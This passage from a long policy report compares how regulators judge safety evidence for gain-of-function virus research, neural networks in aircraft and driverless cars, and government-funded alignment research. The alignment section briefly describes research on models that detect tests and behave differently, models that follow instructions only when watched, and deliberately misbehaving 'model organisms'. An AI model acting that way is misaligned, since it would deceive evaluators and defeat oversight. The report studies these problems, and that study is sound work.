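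| How often a worker is infected | Large outbreaks, original virus | Large outbreaks, modified virus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 laboratory-years | once in 600 | once in 200 | 3 |
| Once in 10,000 laboratory-years | once in 60,000 | once in 20,000 | 3 |

The modified virus is three times as risky in both rows, because the infection rate applies to both viruses and cancels out. An analyst can therefore calculate the relative risk without knowing how often accidents happen. The absolute risk differs by a factor of 100 between the rows, and a government deciding whether to allow the work would want to know which row applies.

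Gryphon's models were far more detailed, but most of their results were also relative. The report concluded that only a small minority of laboratory infections would start even a local outbreak. It found that some modifications, such as making a coronavirus spread more easily between people, would add substantially to the risk, while many others would add little. Officials could therefore concentrate on a few kinds of experiment instead of the whole field.

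### What it could not estimate

NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explained why their firm could not provide it. Human error dominated the risk. In their scenarios for an airborne release, the chance that an exhaust fan would fail was about 30 times smaller than the chance that, if it did, someone would respond wrongly to the alarm. People also make accidents worse, for example by going home without reporting an exposure.

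Yet hardly anyone had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Earlier risk assessments had either left out human error or applied one error rate to every kind of mistake. Ritterson and Casagrande cited only one source of measurements from biological work, a survey of bites to veterinary technicians in Minnesota, and borrowed most of their rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Nobody had the data to tell whether a scientist in protective gear handling an infected ferret would make more or fewer mistakes than a reactor operator.

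Records of past accidents were no better, since the United States had no comprehensive system for reporting them. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote that nobody even appeared to know how many high-containment laboratories were operating. They asked for a national database of accidents and near misses, and for about $5 million a year for research, roughly a thousandth of the budget of the NIH institute that studies infectious diseases. Their consulting firm does such research and stood to gain from this. But they were also pointing out the main weakness of their own report, which makes their account of the gaps more credible.

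Without an absolute figure, the debate about the pause kept returning to how much risk was acceptable. Casagrande raised the possibility of using the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which some laboratories already study, as a benchmark. By this argument, work on a modified virus would be no less acceptable if the virus were no riskier than the 1918 one. But this assumes that the existing work on the 1918 virus is acceptable, which many critics of the field deny.

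### The critics and the ethical analysis

Outsiders had little time to check the results. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015) that he had less than a month to comment before the advisory board met. He confined himself to the chapter on accidents. NIH's role was a further problem, because it had funded the disputed experiments and was now paying for the study of whether they were worth the risk. I have found no sign that this changed Gryphon's results, but sceptics had little reason to treat the process as disinterested.

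NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, according to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, wrote it. He treated acceptability as a matter of degree. A study is easier to justify if it addresses an important question, if its likely benefits outweigh its risks, if no safer method would do, and if the people exposed to the risk get a fair share of the benefits and some say in the decision. He also wanted judgements of risk and benefit to rest on evidence, but Gryphon could not tell officials how large the risk was.

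### From a pause to a review panel

The advisory board reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, namely those likely to produce a virus that could both spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It wanted experts from several fields to review such proposals before anyone funded them. After prompting from Gryphon and others, it also recommended the database of accidents and near misses. In January 2017, the White House published guidance based on the board's report. Ritterson and Casagrande noted with alarm that the guidance did not mention the database.

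HHS adopted a review framework in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that a project's benefits justified its risks and that no safer method could answer the same question. The framework did not specify how applicants should estimate the risk or how low it had to be. It applied to research "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic virus, and Congress's auditors complained in 2023 that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

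By then the panel had reviewed three projects in five years. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do such experiments, which would be a kind of success. Funding agencies may also have read the definition narrowly and sent the panel too few projects. Either way, three cases gave the reviewers almost no practice in judging evidence and gave nobody a reason to invest in better methods. The FDA, by contrast, had thousands of old drugs to re-examine, and to do that it had to write down what counted as a good study.

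In 2024 the government replaced the framework with a broader policy. COGR, an association of research institutions, objected to the burden and said the new rules "vastly" expanded the number of agents and experiments that needed review. The rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace them within 120 days and suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH then cut off such projects in countries it considered hostile or poorly supervised and suspended the rest, according to a notice from the University of Maine.

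The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might fall into that category, the scientist and the university must assess its risks and benefits and show how they will keep it out of that category. A single national body then reviews their case. This is close to a proof-of-safety requirement, since the applicant now has to make the case. But the test is whether experts would generally expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and the policy leaves the new body to write its own criteria.

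SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training, its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the riskiest experiments, welcomed the policy but noted in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that most of its seven categories of dangerous research had appeared in a 2004 report. Officials spent much of the time in between revising their definition of which research was of concern.

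NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects NIH had flagged would stay on hold until it issued guidance and the review body existed. The policy gives agencies 120 days for this in one passage and 180 in another. In mid-November 2026, as the shorter deadline approached, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed the projects as paused and the guidance as pending.

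### What the pause produced

Ritterson and Casagrande believed Gryphon's assessment was the first to deal comprehensively with human error in laboratories. It also showed which missing data mattered most. Rasmussen's reactor study had exposed gaps in its data too, but the nuclear regulator then paid for years of research to fill them. The 2017 framework came with no research money. A 2022 executive order called for investment in applied biosafety research, but the next administration revoked it in March 2025.

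In August 2026 NIH proposed a new biosafety policy that may finally produce accident data. It includes a required template for reporting accidents, and institutions would have to report every incident, including potential exposures, in the two highest of the four levels of laboratory containment (NIH, 2026). The template would address one of Gryphon's complaints, that laboratories did not agree on what to report. The proposal was still a draft in November, more than ten years after the advisory board had asked for a database.

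A form alone will not produce honest reports. Ritterson and Casagrande cited aviation as the model. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly crashed because of the same mistake but had warned only their own colleagues. The government then set up a system for reporting errors without blame. Accident rates have since fallen by about two-thirds, although better aircraft and training must account for part of that. Biologists have less reason to be candid, because journalists can obtain their reports and the 2026 policy can bar violators from federal research funding for up to five years.

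Near misses matter because infections are too rare to study on their own. At the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used, 250 laboratories would have one infection about every two years. Researchers would also have needed steady funding to watch people at work and count their mistakes, which an eight-month contract could not provide. Someone in authority would have had to set an acceptable level of risk, so that applicants could show their projects fell below it. The pause created little pressure for any of this. It directly affected about 20 research groups, none of which could have restarted its work by measuring accident rates, and the government no longer needed evidence once it had a policy.

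Officials published a review procedure three years and two months after the pause began. Twelve years after the start of the pause, they had still not published what evidence about accidents would be sufficient, so the lags to a written standard and to routine use have not ended.

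## Aviation and road-vehicle standards for machine learning

Aircraft makers and carmakers both want to use neural networks in machines whose failure can kill people, so their regulators have to decide what evidence would show that a trained network is safe enough. This problem is closer to alignment verification than the ones drug and reactor regulators face, because nobody can establish what a network will do by reading its design. Aviation regulators have mostly kept neural networks out of critical functions while a committee writes a standard, whereas American road regulators have let driverless taxis carry passengers and collected reports of their crashes.

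### Why the existing software rules fail

Aviation regulators normally accept software that a company develops under DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. The company writes down what the software must do, breaks this into detailed requirements, and tries to trace every piece of code to one of them. It has to remove or justify any code it can't trace.

Testers then measure how much of the code their tests exercise. The coverage required depends on the harm a failure could do, from level A (a crash) to level E (no effect on safety). At level C, where a failure would be serious but unlikely to kill anyone, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For an alarm that should sound when a plane is low and its wheels are up, one pair of tests must differ only in the plane's height and another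 pair only in the position of its wheels.

A neural network can pass these coverage checks and still be useless. Its code consists of a few short loops that multiply numbers by weights, add the results and replace negative totals with zero, so a handful of test images will run every line. A network that recognizes runways and one that has learned nothing can have identical code and differ only in their weights.

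Tracing a trained model back to its requirements also fails, because no requirement explains any individual weight. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee working on a replacement standard, makes this point and adds that people cannot directly understand a trained model's design. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that examined how and why engineers could not rely on the existing standards.

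### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to justify the data and training that produced a model's weights, since they cannot justify the weights themselves. It calls this learning assurance, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes as the agency's equivalent of the development rules for ordinary software. A camera system that finds the runway for the pilot of a small plane can illustrate the steps.

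The developer begins by defining the operating domain, the conditions in which the network should work. For the runway camera, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and an approach angle between 2.5 and 4 degrees. Developers of self-driving cars usually describe the domain as a collection of scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) instead proposes using measurable parameters, along with categories of data the network might encounter. This is more systematic, but photographing runways in every combination of conditions is impractical, since eight parameters with five ranges each already give 390,625 combinations.

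The domain determines what data the developer needs. The images must be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the whole domain, including rare conditions. The developer also has to keep some images out of training for a final test. If photographs of the same airport appear in both sets, the network may pass because it has memorised the airport.

During training, the developer records the network's structure, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and the other settings, so that someone else could repeat the process. EASA also wants a quantified guarantee of generalization, which is a limit on how badly the network will perform on data it has not seen. The simplest such bound comes from the final test. With *n* independent test images, the developer can be 95% confident that

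true error rate ≤ error rate on the test + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

For 10,000 images, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points. If the network made no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule from drug trials would give a tighter limit of 0.03%. Both limits assume that the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see in service. Neither gives the risk per flight, because a camera that misses the runway in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Researchers have derived other bounds on the error rate from the size of a network and its training data, but for large networks these often exceed 100%, so they provide no useful limit.

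In the last step, verification, testers check the network's performance in different parts of the domain and its response to disturbances such as glare. The developer then converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer and tests it again, because the conversion can change its outputs. In service, a monitor can warn the pilot when conditions fall outside the domain.

Every test image in this example has a right answer, because the network's output can be checked against the runway's actual position. An alignment test has no such label for what a system is trying to do. Even in aviation, the procedure depends on defining the operating domain, a step that EASA has left vague. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a way to do this because developers have no further guidance.

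### A standard that keeps slipping

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, set up their joint committee in 2019. They published the gap analysis in April 2021 and a taxonomy of terms in December 2024. The main document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, has taken longer.

By December 2023, the committee had reached draft 5B after several years spent partly on resolving conflicting views, according to SAE Update (2024). SAE members voted on a later draft in early 2025 and submitted about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then invited outsiders to comment until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's official page on EUROCAE's site, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

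The first edition will cover only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only networks whose weights stay fixed once they are in service. Companies cannot use it to certify a network whose failure would be worse than level C, which rules out any network that could cause a crash. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, but the committee has left that technique to a later edition.

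The committee's slides also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That definition is reasonable for a runway detector with a well-defined job, but it would make the test score a proxy for safety in a system that can recognize a test.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. The FAA plans to draw on industry standards, so the committee's delays matter in the United States too.

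Even without a standard, regulators can approve an individual product under conditions written specially for it. But up to 2025 neither agency had announced approval of a neural network for a level A or B job on an airliner. One of the best-known applicants, a partnership between the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne, sought FAA approval for a camera system that detects other aircraft. By mid-2025 the partners had not announced receiving it.

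### What mathematicians can prove about a small network

Engineers can prove claims about some neural networks instead of estimating their error rates. The best-known example is a set developed for ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones turning instructions to avoid other aircraft. Its designers had calculated the best manoeuvre for every situation and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. In 2016 researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks totalling a few megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in its hidden layers and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five possible instructions, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn, including "clear of conflict".

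In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. One such statement was that the network will never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers all of the infinitely many distances and speeds that fit this description, while testers could try only some of them.

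A toy network shows how such a proof works. Suppose it takes a number *x* and outputs max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each max term is a neuron, which contributes zero when it is off and passes on its total when it is on. When *x* is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. When *x* is between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is on and the output is *x*. When *x* is above 1, both are on and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which equals 1. These cases cover every number, so the engineer has proved the claim without testing individual inputs.

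The toy network has only four combinations of on and off, one of which is impossible. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex rules out large groups of them at once. It proved most of the statements its inventors tried, found inputs that violated others, and sometimes ran out of time. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time every known method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Later programs are much faster and handle larger networks. For image recognition, they usually prove something weaker, such as that a small change in pixel brightness will not change the network's answer.

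The statements proved about ACAS Xu also did not guarantee that drones would avoid collisions. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analyzed whole encounters, in which the network gives a series of instructions and the aircraft moves after each one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that responded instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks were an early prototype, and the version of ACAS Xu that the industry standardized kept the tables instead of replacing them with networks. Since collisions remained possible even after proofs about a network this small, the Future of Life Institute's demand for a proof that the most capable AI systems meet their specifications is far beyond current methods.

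### Four standards for cars

Carmakers have several standards, each meant to cover dangers the earlier ones left out. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. These ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D, the strictest.

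A driverless car can kill someone without any malfunction, for instance because its network was never trained on examples of a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. For such cases, ISO 21448 requires engineers to make known dangerous situations acceptably safe and then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

| Standard | First full edition | Danger it addresses | Main evidence |
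|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011 | Electronics that malfunction | Ratings of hazards, and tests traced to requirements |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Working systems that misjudge a situation | A search for dangerous scenarios, and estimates of what remains |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | Gaps in the overall argument for a vehicle with no human driver | A safety case with independent assessment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Errors from training data and learned components | Data requirements, tests, and an argument for each AI component |

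UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800 applies ideas similar to learning assurance to cars. A company could follow all four standards and still not know how many undiscovered dangers its car would encounter on the road.

### The UN regulation and its status

The first UN regulation on automated driving was narrow enough to include a formula. Regulation No. 157, which came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations, originally covered lane keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h. If another car cuts in and its sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact is more than

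*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference between the two cars' speeds. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a short delay. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the system has to cope with anything more than about 1.2 seconds away, so a test driver can stage the manoeuvre and see whether the car passes.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted a far broader framework, which covers any system that does all the driving within its stated domain. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the framework's central principle, that the system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), manufacturers must submit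 a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Auditors check how manufacturers manage safety, and manufacturers must report collisions and other critical events after deployment. The framework assumes that a car will not change its own driving behaviour by learning on the road.

It has no general counterpart to the cut-in formula. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces an explanation by the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, who said the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Guidance on interpreting the rules is still in draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed amendment under which manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, with no single approach presumed better. This would let manufacturers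 use new methods, but also help define the standard they have to meet.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, officials expect to vote on the guidance in March 2027, and the agenda for the next phase of work, which runs to 2028, includes how to test whether a safety case is suitable and how to generate the evidence for it. Governments have therefore agreed to require safety cases but have not yet agreed on how to judge them.

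The framework consists of two texts with different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where officials approve vehicles before sale. It can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027, because governments have six months to object under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is too early for Regulation No. 185. The other text is a technical standard for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, where it will not be binding until governments write it into their own rules.

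### How many miles would be enough

Developers could try to avoid arguments about safety cases by driving until the statistics were convincing. Suppose that people die in crashes at a rate of *r* per mile and that the deaths occur independently. The chance of driving *m* miles without a death is then e^(−*rm*). It falls to 5% when

*m* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

The 3/*n* rule applies to miles driven as it does to patients. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, a developer would need about 272 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than average. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated a figure of 275 million in 2016. Showing that the cars had less than a tenth of the average death rate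 would take ten times as many miles without a death.

Less serious crashes happen far more often, so developers can collect evidence about them much sooner. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, calculated the rates below of injuries and airbag deployments for human drivers in the cities where it operates. The death rate is NHTSA's national figure.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
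|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

It takes far fewer miles to show that a system is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system had six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, a 1,000-mile test would produce at least one crash 95% of the time. Krueger described this asymmetry to the Canadian committee.

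### What Waymo's crashes show

The most recent peer-reviewed study of Waymo's crash rates, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police records for human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving injuries, airbag deployment or suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

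This record of 56.7 million miles is good evidence about injuries, but it is only a fifth of the distance needed to assess the death rate. Average human drivers would have about a 54% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the number in the table. Its own figures, which use the methods of the peer-reviewed study, imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death; human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate of such crashes is probably no more than a seventh of the human rate. The count may rise because Waymo excludes a crash from this category until it has the police report.

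Waymo's 271.3 million miles are not enough to establish whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver did nothing wrong. Counting this death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles. The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's routes, which in these data exclude freeways. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant finding about fatalities and does not report them separately.

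Waymo employees wrote the main studies, so readers have reason to want confirmation. Outsiders can check the crashes against reports that NHTSA requires, but they depend on Waymo for the number of miles. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars and human drivers, so it needs no mileage data. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, but they cannot show how often either group crashes.

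All this evidence concerns past versions of the software in places without much snow. Waymo combines every release in its totals because each one alone has too few miles, and it relies on its own safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. The comparison is also mostly with average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. The industry's best evidence therefore does not directly show compliance with its main regulation, the UN regulation that requires a car to match a competent and careful driver. Waymo explains that it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

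### Waiting for a standard or learning on the road

The same arithmetic explains much of aviation's caution. Regulators want equipment failures that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that for one system would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Regulators therefore have to judge how a company developed its software, and their usual way of doing so doesn't work for neural networks. For level C equipment, the limit is about one failure in 100,000 hours, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year could check in one year. The committee says it stopped at level C because the technology is new, but level C is also about the strictest level at which operating experience could confirm its methods.

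Driving has a much worse safety record than flying. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the American road death rate is about one per three million hours of driving, around 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. Crashes involving human drivers killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024. If driverless cars are as much safer as Waymo's injury figures suggest, delaying them until there is a perfect standard would lead to more deaths. Airlines have no comparable argument for hurrying, because flying is already very safe.

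American law makes it easier to learn from driverless cars on the road. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule requires them to prove that a driverless car drives well before they deploy it, although California and some other states require permits. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems.

When engineers and regulators learn from accidents, people get hurt. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers following ISO 21448 are supposed to look for unknown dangers of this kind, but Cruise's engineers had not prepared the car for this one. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up the taxi business. The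 state could act in time because, as with a harmful drug, the injuries happen one at a time and the company can withdraw the product.

### New methods and written-down practice

Most of these standards record what engineers already knew. ISO 26262 adapted an older standard for industrial electronics. The safety case in UL 4600 came from industries such as nuclear power, rail and offshore oil. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* describes the process at the core of the new joint aviation standard and surveys existing guidelines from aviation, cars and other industries. Machine learning researchers had been setting aside test data for decades before EASA asked for it. Writing these practices down is still useful because every developer can then see what to do and officials have something to check.

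University researchers developed Reluplex, a new method, partly to meet the need to certify networks such as those for ACAS Xu, and the FAA helped pay for the work. But no company needed Reluplex to win an approval it was already seeking. The case is better evidence that a regulator's unsolved problem can attract researchers than that a strict rule will make companies solve one.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order gave researchers data that companies might otherwise have kept to themselves. Researchers then had to work out how to compare driverless fleets fairly with human drivers. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to match. It also adjusts for how dangerous each part of a city is. These methods are modest extensions of ordinary traffic research, but regulators and companies can now use them to measure how the safety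 of driverless cars compares with that of human drivers, which they previously argued about. The order made failures visible but did not require anyone to prove safety.

One approach to reducing the number of test miles is to make dangerous situations artificially common. If a sudden cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles, testers can stage it every 10 miles in a simulator and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* instead selects 118 representative cases and weights the results to estimate an accident rate. Both approaches require testers to know which situations matter and how often they occur, so they save a great deal of driving only when the dangers are familiar.

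### The two lags

Aviation law required proof that equipment was safe long before anyone wanted to install a neural network, so the lags have no obvious starting date. If we count from 2019, when the joint committee formed, the first official guidance took about two years. EASA published it in December 2021 for systems that assist people, and in March 2024 extended it to systems that make decisions under human oversight. The guidance is provisional, and EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* describes its purpose as anticipating future requirements. The industry standard was still a draft after seven years. Routine use has not begun, and nobody has a finished method for the most critical systems.

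The UN forum began work on automated driving in 2015, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, so it took 11 years to adopt a general regulation. By the strict definition, the lag to a written standard will be close to zero, because the same text describes the required evidence and makes it compulsory. That figure makes the regulation look better than it is, because governments are still working out how to judge the evidence.

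Neither lag has started in the United States, because no federal rule requires proof before deployment. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, and the peer-reviewed study that included serious injuries appeared less than five years later. Evidence about deaths may follow fairly soon. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 and at that pace would pass 430 million miles in total in the spring of 2027, although each additional fatal crash would raise the distance required.

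## Government funding of alignment research

Governments can also try to fund the missing science. This worked for reactors in the 1970s, when Rasmussen's team had fault trees and operating data to use, but not in 1965, when the AEC paid for estimates and got nothing usable. The clearest attempt for alignment is the Alignment Project, a British-led fund that has awarded over £27 million. It is an early sign that governments want evidence about alignment, although the scheme does not require companies to have that evidence to win a grant or sell a product.

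### Paying for work or for results

A government can pay for research as it happens or promise money for a result. A grant lets people start work without capital of their own, and the government bears the loss if the idea fails. A reward costs nothing until someone succeeds, but officials must be able to recognize success. When the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, judges could test an entry by sailing to a port whose position they already knew.

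Nobody can use this method to check a claim that a highly capable system is aligned, but a government could still offer a prize for something narrower. In an exercise in *Affirmative safety*, a developer has to pick out the models that follow instructions only when they think someone is watching. The exercise has a right answer because researchers planted the deception. The winner would have a useful tool for detecting planted deception, but it would not test whether a system is aligned.

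The Alignment Project normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, according to the AI Security Institute, which runs the project.

### How the fund chose its projects

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, launched a fund for alignment research on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund offered grants of up to £1 million for researchers, up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and private investment for start-ups. The first backers included public bodies in Britain and Canada, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and the AI developer Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute joined in February 2026, when the total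 passed £27 million.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before expert review. The institute announced 60 winners, about one in 13 applicants. If all of the programme's £27 million went to them, the average award was about £450,000.

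These numbers suggest that a lack of money was holding back some of this research. But AISI turned down most of the applications before asking for full proposals, so there were far fewer good ideas than applicants. Krueger doubted whether investment could produce tests that show that a system is safe, and a large number of applications doesn't show that it could.

### Few described projects are about verification

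The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Both questions are about making systems safer. Answering the second would require a way to tell whether a design had worked, but the agenda does not include producing evidence for an outside judge as a separate goal.

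*The Alignment Project by UK AISI* notes that many of its questions concern scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work too difficult for people to check directly. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides which is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites theoretical results showing that such a judge can check a complex claim with much less effort than it would need to solve the problem alone. It also warns that honest debaters could still use the transcript to disclose information they should not.

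Descriptions of six funded projects by AISI and the winners' own institutions give an idea of the range.

| Project | Where | What it studies | Bearing on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test awareness | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Models that detect tests and behave differently in them | Direct |
| Scientist AI | LawZero | A system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Indirect |
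| Precision optimisation | Stanford | Training with more predictable outcomes | Indirect |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Stanford | How training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system | Indirect |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Stanford | The data a system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Slight |
| Mechanism and information design | Yale and MIT | Incentives and rules around deployed systems, including what they remember | Slight |

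Only one of the six projects is mainly about verification. AISI chose three of the six to show variety, and six projects are too few to estimate what share of all 60 are mainly about verification.

The ELLIS Institute (2026) says its grant will pay five researchers to study evaluation awareness full time for two years. They plan to publish benchmarks, methods for probing a model's internals, and recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that others can study them. A regulator would need tools like these to trust any behavioural test.

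The indirect projects could matter more if they succeed. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach with today's optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser designed so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If that held for large networks, a developer might be able to calculate how likely training was to produce a given kind of model. The developer would still have to know which kinds are misaligned, and the project on a mathematical model of misalignment, described in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, might help with that.

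Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise it for seeking "provable guarantees of alignment", according to the AI Security Institute. Such guarantees are a distant goal, given how hard it was to prove anything useful about the small collision-avoidance networks.

Results have only begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. As its title indicates, it tests a method of training models to behave well, which is closer to checking a safety technique than to certifying a finished system. Dirk Bergemann, who leads the Yale and MIT project, also published work with colleagues in 2026 on giving AI systems incentives to be honest when nobody knows their preferences or abilities. The grant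 may have funded that work. Because the two-year funding began only around early 2026, the shortage of results is not evidence against the programme.

### A second round that did not open

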